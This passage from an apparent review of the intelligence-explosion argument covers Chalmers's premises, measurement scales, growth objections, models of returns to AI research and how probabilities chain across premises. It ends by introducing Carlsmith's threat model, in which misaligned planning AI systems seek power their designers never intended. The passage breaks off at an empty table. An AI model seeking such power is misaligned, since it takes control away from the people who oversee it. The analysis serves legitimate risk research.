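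Some facts survive a change of scale. The order of the machines stays the same, and Ord points out that taking logarithms can't turn unlimited growth into limited growth. A scale that squeezes an unlimited range into a finite one can. His example is a system whose reliability on some kind of task rises to 100% on a certain date. Its average time between failures goes to infinity on that date, but all that has happened is that it has stopped making mistakes. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning that a quantity becomes infinite only because of how they measure it. (That is a different use of "singularity" from Chalmers's.)

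We can name a task that would demonstrate superintelligence and ask how many generations of machines it would take to build one that can do it. The answer doesn't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, but people would still have to agree on the task.

The repeated step fails at once on one exact measure of intelligence. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks machines by the computable ordinals they know, which are, roughly, numbers that continue the count past infinity and that a program can describe. If a designer knows its product's code and knows that the product is truthful about mathematics, the designer can in effect work out what the product knows and go further, so the product ranks as less intelligent. The paper leaves open the possibility that collaborating designers could avoid this result if one of them writes part of the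 code and keeps it secret from the other.

This result counts against an explosion only if the measure is a good one, and the measure treats designers as knowing whatever they could infer in principle. In practice, people who know every line of a chess program still lose to it, and developers of today's AI systems can't be sure that their products are truthful. But the result does show that the proportionality thesis isn't true by definition, since it is false under this precise definition of "more intelligent."

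### The version with two capacities

Chalmers offers a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. It uses two capacities, G and H. An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. H is a capacity we care about that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

Write G(x) for a system's score and G′(x) for the highest score of any system that it can build. To start the process, we must be able to build something with more G than we have. After that, whenever one of our successors, a, has more G than another, b, the following must hold:

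G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

If we score 100 and build a programmer that scores 110, it can build one that scores at least 121, and so on. This is the proportionality thesis with programming in place of intelligence, so the new version still faces the dispute about returns. It also still faces the problem of scale, because the condition depends on ratios of scores, and someone would have to say what makes one programmer 10% better than another.

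The link between G and H can be much looser. Chalmers only requires that for any level of H, there is some level of G high enough to guarantee it. He imagines that a hundredfold gain in H takes a thousandfold gain in G, which at 10% per generation means 73 generations instead of 49. But the condition would still hold if H grew far more slowly relative to G. If H were the logarithm of G, a hundredfold gain in H from our level would take nearly 4,800 generations. Anyone who argues that H will explode soon has to show that H rises with G and that it rises fast enough.

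The advocate also has to show that the link between G and H holds in machines. Many mental abilities go together in people, but Chalmers accepts that they might not in artificial systems. Ord points out that much recent progress in AI comes from training on problems where a program can check the answer. Even with unlimited computing power, such training might not produce systems that do well on problems without that check. If G is computing efficiency, it could then explode while many kinds of H levelled off.

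Chalmers has two replies to this worry. First, the link only has to hold within one type of system, provided that the designers can keep building that type. Second, G doesn't have to lead to H itself, as long as it leads to the ability to build systems that have H. For instance, he finds it implausible that better designers would be happier, but somewhat more plausible that they would be better at designing happy systems. The second reply only works if the designers choose to build those systems, and they might not.

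The philosopher Ned Block doubted that there is a single capacity to amplify. According to *The Singularity, Again*, a blog report of a discussion with Chalmers, Block suggested that human intelligence may be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. The version with two capacities can still hold if programming is one of the tricks and amplifies itself. But if the tricks are separate, there is less reason to expect the others to improve as programming does.

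### Limits, diminishing returns and hill-leaping

Even if we settle on a capacity, it may not amplify itself. Chalmers calls the possible reasons structural obstacles. We might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything more intelligent than ourselves. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the limit, and he relies on his arguments for premises 1 and 2 to show that we can build something more intelligent than ourselves.

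He takes diminishing returns more seriously. He replies that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities could lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10%. He points out that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This example shows that better designers can make far better products. But Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing, as the repeated step would require. We also can't call the difference between Turing and an average person small without choosing a scale.

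The comparison also leaves out the difficulty of the next task. A machine at 110 may well be 10% better than we are at building another machine at 110. To continue the series, it has to build one at 121, and that could be more than 10% harder. Walsh, as Yampolskiy quotes him, expects early improvements to be easy and later ones to be very difficult. Walsh also objects that a system can be intelligent enough to do a task without being able to improve its intelligence at it. For example, a chess champion may have no idea how to build a better chess player. This objection is weaker if G is the ability to program AI systems, because then the task is to make the improvement.

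Designers might also get stuck. Possible designs can be pictured as points on a landscape, with better designs higher up. A designer who makes only small improvements climbs a hill and stops at the top, where every small change leads down, even if there is a mountain nearby. Chalmers replies that designs can vary in so many ways that there is likely to be some way up. He adds that designers can also practise "hill-leaping", going straight to a promising area they see some distance away.

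Engineers do sometimes abandon a design for a quite different one, so hill-leaping is a good reply to the worry about getting stuck on one hill. It's a weaker reply to diminishing returns, because a designer has to identify a distant area of better designs before leaping to it, and such areas might get harder to find as designs improve. Leaping also doesn't help if no better design exists.

If returns do diminish, Chalmers relies instead on speed and numbers. He imagines a being that achieves as much in one second as hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. If that being isn't as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse, he says, it is at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. This argument may be enough for anyone worried about the consequences, but it doesn't defend premise 3 as he stated it, because he had stipulated that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence.

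### What would it mean for intelligence to explode?

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter agrees with nearly all of Chalmers's paper but presses this question in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He imagines a society of simulated people in a virtual world. If faster computers speed up the people and their world equally, the people notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. Outside observers soon can't keep up, and eventually they may see only what looks like noise, because fully compressed information looks random. Neither group experiences an intelligence explosion, and Hutter asks whether one has happened.

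Chalmers replies that he expects the speed-up to be uneven, so insiders would probably have something slower to compare themselves with, and they could notice changes in their own algorithms. He grants that speed is hard to distinguish from intelligence, and suggests separating faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which gains count as intelligence. An explosion could also happen without anyone being in a position to notice it. A more useful test is whether later machines can solve problems that earlier ones couldn't solve even with far more time. Hutter says that people aren't just faster than dogs, and a dog given a thousand years would still not learn algebra.

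Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses it clearly does, because nobody can play better than a perfect strategy. For the world in general, he uses a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A formal version gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, based on its average performance across all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. On this scale, if people already score more than 0.01, nothing can ever be a hundred times as intelligent as we are. (It is a little harsh of Chalmers to say that nobody focused on the structure of intelligence space, given how much of Hutter's commentary is about this.)

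Whether a measure of intelligence has an upper limit can depend on the scale. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score I rises steadily to a perfect 1. On the scale 1/(1 − I), its score goes to infinity at the same moment. He doubts that this would be a real explosion, since a program just below perfection hardly differs from one slightly closer to it. But a tiny advantage near the top might decide which of two agents survives, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race. So even a good formal measure doesn't tell us how much a given gain would matter. Chalmers's argument depends most on how far intelligence can rise above the human level. Hutter doubts that people are near the maximum but can't rule it out.

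### The superteacher

Chalmers reports a teacher's parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone we train to teach better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect that to happen. Since the parody has almost the same form as Good's argument, the form alone can't be a good reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

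Chalmers suggests that the parody may fail in two places. One is the first step, because ordinary teacher training produces ordinary teachers and there is no obvious way to extend it to produce a superteacher. Premise 2 is the matching step for AI, and it has a stronger case because developers can often improve a learning program in ways that nobody can improve a teacher-training course.

The other is the repeated step. A teacher who is 10% better than another doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may make the returns diminish. This problem doesn't transfer directly to machines. A teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, but a machine that designs another machine may be able to change the new machine's hardware, basic design and way of learning.

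But Ord also considers an AI system that keeps redesigning the software around it while the underlying model stays fixed. He expects some gains but thinks they are very unlikely to lead to an intelligence explosion. Much like the superteacher, this system can improve how it uses its abilities without changing what limits them.

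## Growth objections and the models that test them

An intelligence explosion won't happen if the gains in intelligence shrink too quickly from one generation of machines to the next. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that advocates have given too little reason to think the gains won't shrink that quickly. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he questions the growth that advocates expect after that.

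Thorstad attacks the strong hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control our future. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. Thorstad says the most common model is instead hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. In the version he takes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

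Growth like this has stopped before. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. So even if AI were growing hyperbolically today, advocates would still have to show that the growth will last.

### Thorstad's evidence

Apart from a general point about the burden of proof, Thorstad gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

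One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs that US regulators approved, but in the 2000s it led to less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more labour and capital, as research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold. Thorstad doesn't think machine researchers would escape this problem, because they too would have fewer easy ideas left to find.

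Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time but can't reduce the rest, the program runs only ten times faster. Improving hardware takes mines, factories and power plants, and a single slow process can delay the whole cycle of improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, identifies another bottleneck in the difficulty of telling whether a change is an improvement. Systems that train on their own output do well in areas such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but get worse where it can't. This is good evidence for Thorstad's view, though the survey could cover leading companies' internal work only where they had published it.

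His third reason is physical limits. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy, and a circuit can carry only so much energy before it overheats. New chip plants cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the others think it has already ended.

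Finally, Thorstad argues that performance grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 study in which Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If intelligence responds to hardware in this way, it can grow exponentially only if hardware grows faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would require hardware to grow faster still.

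The last objection depends heavily on the scale used to measure intelligence, since linear gains in chess ratings are exponential gains in the odds of winning. But choosing a different scale doesn't fully answer Thorstad. An advocate who says that computers became millions of times more intelligent has to explain why such gains would make a machine proportionately better at designing other machines, when fifty years of them did not obviously do so.

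### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's main evidence that gains won't shrink is his comparison between Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this comparison covers only one moment, at the start of computing, when good ideas were still easy to find. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. The comparison therefore concerns design ability and gives little support to the proportionality thesis, which links design ability to intelligence.

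Bostrom's defence starts from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Intelligence explodes if optimisation power stays high and recalcitrance stays low for long enough.

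Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are that engineers could quickly simplify the first brain emulation, give a system far more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but thinks they show only that new technologies improve. He notes that humanity already has the whole Library of Congress and that the benefit has been limited. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system might become general enough to work on its own improvement. Thorstad says these restate the hope behind the hypothesis without adding evidence for it.

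Under this ratio, growth is exponential if optimisation power rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant. Bostrom keeps the first assumption but supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which makes the rate of change proportional to *I*² and growth hyperbolic. To support this, he asks us to suppose that roughly constant effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every eighteen months. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, given the eighteenfold fall in research productivity, and that hardware capacity isn't the same as intelligence. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising.

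He is right about the effort, but his conclusion about hardware doesn't follow if recalcitrance is, as Bostrom defines it, effort per *unit* of improvement. The eighteenfold figure is for effort per *doubling*, and each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the last. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If a doubling took eighteen times the effort by the end, each added transistor took less than a hundred-thousandth of the effort it had at the start. So hardware recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as 1/*I*.

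Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore rests on his claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware. If intelligence rose only linearly while transistor counts rose exponentially, each unit of intelligence took eighteen times the effort by the end. This dispute, too, depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

### Walsh's other objections

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) shared several of these doubts and added others. He expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years, but doubted that runaway growth would produce it and suspected that people would have to do much of the programming themselves.

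He asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point. It's one region on a range that runs from cockroaches upwards, and science has a long record of showing that we aren't special. Replying that we are special because we can design intelligent machines assumes that we can design one good enough to start an explosion, which is what the argument has to prove. But there is another reason to single out the human level. As long as people have to do some of the work in AI research, they limit how fast it can go. AI that can do all of their tasks removes that limit, whether or not human intelligence is special in any other way.

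Walsh also appeals to computational complexity, the study of how fast problems get harder as they get bigger. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Some problems are impossible for any ordinary computer, however fast. These limits would restrict a superintelligence at certain tasks, but they apply to us too, and they don't rule out a machine that is far better than we are at research. Walsh acknowledges that AI often relies on methods that work well in practice, though he thinks these have limits too.

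He borrows a related worry, the "complexity brake", from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. As scientists go deeper into a subject such as the mind, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. So AI could improve exponentially and still make little progress if the problems it has to solve get harder even faster.

One of his points is now out of date. In 2016 he could say that deep learning had got better at recognising speech but no better at improving deep learning, which people still had to do. Chen and colleagues name two systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, that have discovered algorithms which developers then used in building AI. AI is therefore already contributing to its own development, though this is far from an intelligence explosion.

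### Returns to research

Most of these objections are based on the claim that progress gets harder. Careful advocates agree, so the disagreement is about whether the difficulty grows faster than the researchers improve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, reduces this question to one quantity, the returns to research (*r*), which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. "Software" means everything in AI development except the hardware, such as algorithms, training methods and data.

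If *S* is the level of software and *E* is the total research effort so far, then by definition *S* = *E*ʳ in suitable units. Now suppose AI does all the research and computing power is fixed.

1. To double *S*, total effort *E* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.
2. Doubling *S* also doubles the research done per month, because the same chips can now do twice as much research.
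3. The time for a doubling is the effort it needs divided by the effort per month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

(The amount of research per month also rises *during* each doubling. It rises by the same proportion every time, so this doesn't change the result.)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
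|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.71 times | the same | 2 times |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |

When *r* is above 1, progress speeds up. With *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and when it is below 1, growth slows down.

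Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. Even with *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 41% more effort than the last. Thorstad therefore has to show that research productivity falls fast enough to bring *r* below 1, not just that it falls, and his example of semiconductors suggests that it doesn't. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, which makes *r* roughly 5. Forethought reports similar figures for computing hardware, about 7 over the long run and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though these may be too high. Growth in chip-making didn't become explosive, because the effort came from people and money, and better chips didn't automatically supply more of either.

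### What the model leaves out

The model treats *r* as constant, but if there is a limit to how much intelligence a fixed amount of hardware can support, *r* must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Forethought accepts this, but sees no reason why the limit should be just above the level of the first AI systems able to do all the research.

It also measures research output, while Chalmers's argument is about intelligence. Software counts as having doubled when research output doubles, even if the gain comes from running twice as many copies of the same researcher. Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as greater intelligence, and he shouldn't count a larger number of equally clever machines either. A value of *r* above 1 would therefore show that research output explodes, but we would need a further argument that the output includes an AI++.

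The model also ignores the time it takes to train and test a new system. With *r* = 2, the twentieth doubling would take about twelve hours, while leading systems have often needed months of training. Forethought answers that better algorithms could shorten training. If training became thirty times more efficient, developers could make each run three times shorter and still use ten times as much effective computing power. But Ord points out that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time to go round the loop rapidly approaches zero. If no doubling could take less than a month, growth in the *r* = 2 column would stop accelerating after eight doublings and settle into one doubling a month. Growth would no longer be hyperbolic, but software would still improve about four-thousandfold every year.

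The model leaves out some factors that would help the advocate's case. Computing power wouldn't stay fixed, because companies would keep buying chips and AI could help design better ones.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* before research is fully automated, because humans also produce software improvements. Forethought relies mostly on work by Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

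Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures miss. Developers can combine better training with better ways of using a finished model, and new systems can do things that old ones couldn't. Eth and Davidson think each of these might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and their best guess is 1 to 4. But the estimates count only researchers as effort, and the researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year. If the added computing power was responsible for much of the progress, *r* would be lower with fixed hardware. For this case they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

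Those are the outer columns of the table, where ten doublings take either about three years or about a thousand. The guess doesn't establish whether the true value is above or below 1, but it does show that an explosion driven by software alone is worth taking seriously, which most sceptics would not have granted.

Later data haven't settled the value of *r*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given level of capability has been falling. Most lie between 2.5-fold a year for the first phase of training and tenfold a year for the whole process, though one study puts progress on small systems at only 1.5-fold. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold. Excluding the figure for small systems, these estimates put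 *r* between about 0.8 and 1.9 if research effort grew as fast as the supply of chips, and between about 1.3 and 3.3 if it grew only twofold a year. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as research effort, and there are no public data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI systems as researchers.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and his co-authors, nine economists in all, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as people and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It needs the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

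- the return to research, which is essentially *r*
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

The table above assumes that the last two factors multiply to 1. They could easily multiply to less, for instance if AI helps with coding but people still have to choose the experiments.

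The economists then measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, and ask how much a one-point gain raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining at 15% or more per point. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply only about 9% since coding agents appeared. So Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it has been getting stronger. (They also mention METR's time horizon, which is based on how long the tasks are that an AI system can complete. It is probably the best candidate for the exponentially rising measure that Thorstad asked for, though they say that both measures have flaws.)

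The gap between 9% and 15% doesn't justify strong conclusions. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The same economists also make Thorstad's point about bottlenecks more precise. Suppose AI speeds up work on one component of a system but not on another that the system needs just as much. Progress jumps, then stalls as the neglected component comes to account for most of the cost, a pattern they call a growth spurt. A component may also have a low ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. And AI could get rapidly better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms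 without getting much better at anything else. In each case the loop could pass the threshold for a while without producing superintelligence.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches nearly the same threshold using a reproduction number, an idea borrowed from the study of epidemics. The number compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder the next improvement has become. If it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they shrink. In the simple model above, the number equals *r*. The paper is a preprint and its numerical scenarios are illustrative, but the basic mathematics is standard and agrees with the economists' result.

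Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of an explosion. A company that doubles its spending on people and chips can speed up a great deal without changing the reproduction number, and a loop whose number has just passed 1 may look ordinary for some time. Data from a single company could also mislead. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 for their own improvements, and each also passes on effects worth 0.5 to the other. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a number of 1.1. Burtsev agrees with Walsh that the threshold need not fall at any particular level of intelligence.

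### Too many researchers at once

All these estimates assume that more researchers keep speeding up research, however many there already are. Trammell, an economist at Epoch and one of Cunningham's co-authors, thinks this is implausible (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). A second factory that makes the same goods as the first doubles output, but a second research team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and put the results together.

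He gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools could shorten the process, such as a simulator that lets the engineers try many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and his model has three outcomes:

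- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds and *r* decides the matter.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't keep raising it.

In this model, an explosion on fixed inputs still requires an *r* above 1, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He also lists reasons why AI researchers might work together better than people do. They can share code and results immediately, and developers might be able to make them think more differently from one another than people do. At present they think much more alike than people do, which he considers a severe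 limitation. He suggests testing the idea by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents start to repeat one another's work. So far there has been very little research on this.

### Which versions the objections reach

Thorstad's objections target sustained growth over many orders of magnitude, and they are strongest against it. He allows that falling research productivity may not matter much for progress only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes roughly this position in reply to recent philosophical critics. It holds that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety.

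The growth models support that reply. Forethought works through a case with *r* = 0.7, where each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and supposes that software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If the pattern continued, it would improve a thousandfold in about four and a half years, even though progress slows throughout. The result depends on the fast start, which is a guess, but it shows that a short burst of rapid progress doesn't require *r* to be above 1.

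Chalmers's version lies between these. He claims only that AI++ will follow AI+ within decades, unless defeaters intervene. Thorstad himself calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years, a constant percentage rate, would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. So Chalmers doesn't need hyperbolic growth, and the objections that rule it out may not refute his premise 3.

| Objection | Growth to infinity | AI++ within decades of AI+ | A burst of months or a few years |
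|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Fatal if *r* is below 1 or falls below it | Serious if *r* soon falls well below 1 | Weak if progress starts fast |
| Bottlenecks | Fatal if even one can't be removed | Serious if removing them takes decades | May confine the burst to a few skills |
| Physical limits | Fatal | Matter only if they lie below AI++ | Weak if software drives the burst |
| Performance lags behind hardware | Depends on the scale | Serious if most gains have to come from hardware | May make the burst less important |
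| Limits on parallel research | Can prevent or delay it | Can slow it | Weak until there are very many AI researchers |

The middle column is the hardest to judge because it depends on whether *r* stays high enough all the way from AI+ to AI++. All the estimates of *r* come from AI systems below that range, and mostly from research that people did.

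## How the number and order of steps change the verdict

The estimates of *r* bear on only one of Chalmers's premises, that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. To judge how likely his conclusion is, we also need probabilities for the other two premises and a way to combine all three. People usually multiply them, which is correct with the right probabilities. But they often use the wrong ones, and the answer can then depend on how many premises an author happened to use.

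### Judging each step given the earlier ones

For three steps, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Every step after the first has a *conditional* probability, meaning how likely it is if the earlier steps have happened. For premise 2, this is how likely AI+ is to follow if human-level AI already exists. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen calculates the probability of a singularity by multiplying the probability of human-level AI within 100 years by the conditional probabilities of the later steps.

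Premises 2 and 3 are "if" sentences, so it is easy to assign them the wrong probability. In elementary logic, "if there is AI, there will be AI+" is false only if AI exists and AI+ doesn't follow. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance must therefore give this sentence at least a 90% chance of being true, whatever they think about AI+. The probability to use in the chain is that of AI+ given that AI exists, which the same person might put at 5%.

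The supposition also matters because the steps may succeed or fail for the same underlying reason. Suppose that building intelligent machines is either easy or hard, and that we think these equally likely. If it's easy, each of the three steps has a 95% chance of succeeding, and if it's hard, each has a 45% chance. Someone who judges the steps separately would give each one the average, 70%, and multiply to get 34%. The correct probability that all three succeed is the average of 0.95³ and 0.45³, which is 47%. The probabilities of the steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, are 70%, 79% and 86%. They rise because each success makes it more likely that the problem is easy.

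The supposition can also lower the probability of the next step. Someone who imagines AI arriving through brain emulation, which isn't extendible on its own, may find AI+ less likely to follow than they first thought.

### Two premises or three

Chalmers first states the argument with two premises, that there will be AI+ and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He then splits the first into the claims that there will be AI and that AI will lead to AI+. A reader who assigns each premise a probability of 0.8 gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with two premises and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 with three, even though the conclusion is the same and the reader has learned nothing new about machines.

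This reader is inconsistent. By Chalmers's definitions every AI+ is also an AI, so the probability of AI+ has to equal the probability of AI times the probability of AI+ given AI. The reader gave AI+ a probability of 0.8 in the short version, but in the long version it comes to 0.64. There are two ways to fix this:

- Keep 0.8 for AI+ and raise the two new premises until they multiply to 0.8, for example to 0.9 and 0.89. Both versions then give 0.64.
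- Keep 0.8 for each new premise and lower AI+ to 0.64. Both versions then give 0.51.

Whether the reader should keep their original estimate or lower it depends on how they arrived at it, not on the arithmetic. If they had already thought about how AI+ would come about, keeping it makes more sense. If 0.8 was a quick guess, writing out the extra step may have revealed a difficulty they had overlooked, and they should lower their estimate. The effect grows with the number of steps. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each give 0.11, and each would have to be about 0.96 to bring the result back to 0.64.

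The order of the steps doesn't change a consistent reader's answer, but it changes which questions they have to think about. If we first ask whether there will be AI++, the only hard question is the first, because given AI++, the probability that there will have been systems at least as intelligent as AI and AI+ is 1. Chalmers's order is more useful because it begins with the stage people know most about. With this order, though, people who spend a long time discussing what superintelligent machines would do may come to treat the earlier steps as settled, which is close to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint about treating a possibility as a fact.

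### Plausible steps and an unlikely conclusion

A long argument seems stronger than it is when every step is plausible and nobody multiplies the probabilities. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of holding, given the earlier ones, have only a 35% chance of all holding. Words such as "likely" make the drop harder to notice because they don't give numbers to multiply. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012) defends the claims that there is "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it comes, "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI will follow. If "substantial" means 50% and "good" means 60%, the chance of both is 30%, which is lower than either phrase suggests but may well be high enough to worry about.

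Experiments support the idea that people overestimate how likely a chain of events is. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a choice of bets. Most preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, rather than once from a bag that was half red. The first bet has a 48% chance of winning and the second has a 50% chance. People seem to start from the 90% and adjust too little for the number of draws.

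The probability of each claim by itself doesn't determine the probability that all of them are true. If three claims each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true can be anywhere from 40%, if no two are ever false at once, to 80%, if they are always true or false together. Multiplying the three figures, which gives 51%, is justified only if the claims are independent or if each figure after the first already assumes that the earlier claims are true.

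### The multiple-stage fallacy

Chains can also seem weaker than they are. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes an estimate the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015 of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 75%.

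The 2% may have been reasonable in advance, since the result surprised many people. The mistake was more likely in the last two stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so Silver should have given the last two something like 80% and 90%. He could still have kept his 2% by giving each of the first four about 41%.

In what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Most people are reluctant to give probabilities near 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Knowing about overconfidence can make this worse, because 95% sounds rash even when a stage would be that likely once the earlier ones had happened. Yudkowsky calls this "a doomed methodology" and recommends never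 using it.

That goes too far, because the multiplication rule is a theorem. Silver's mistake was to estimate each stage's probability without assuming that the earlier stages had happened. Another mistake is to include a stage that the outcome doesn't need. For example, people might build AI++ themselves, so a chain that includes Good's loop gives only the probability of reaching AI++ by that route, which is lower than the total probability of AI++.

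### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), is about danger from AI. Carlsmith considers systems that can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. He calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. A misaligned APS system seeks power in ways its designers didn't intend. All the premises are about what happens by 2070, and he judges each one assuming the earlier ones hold.

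| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
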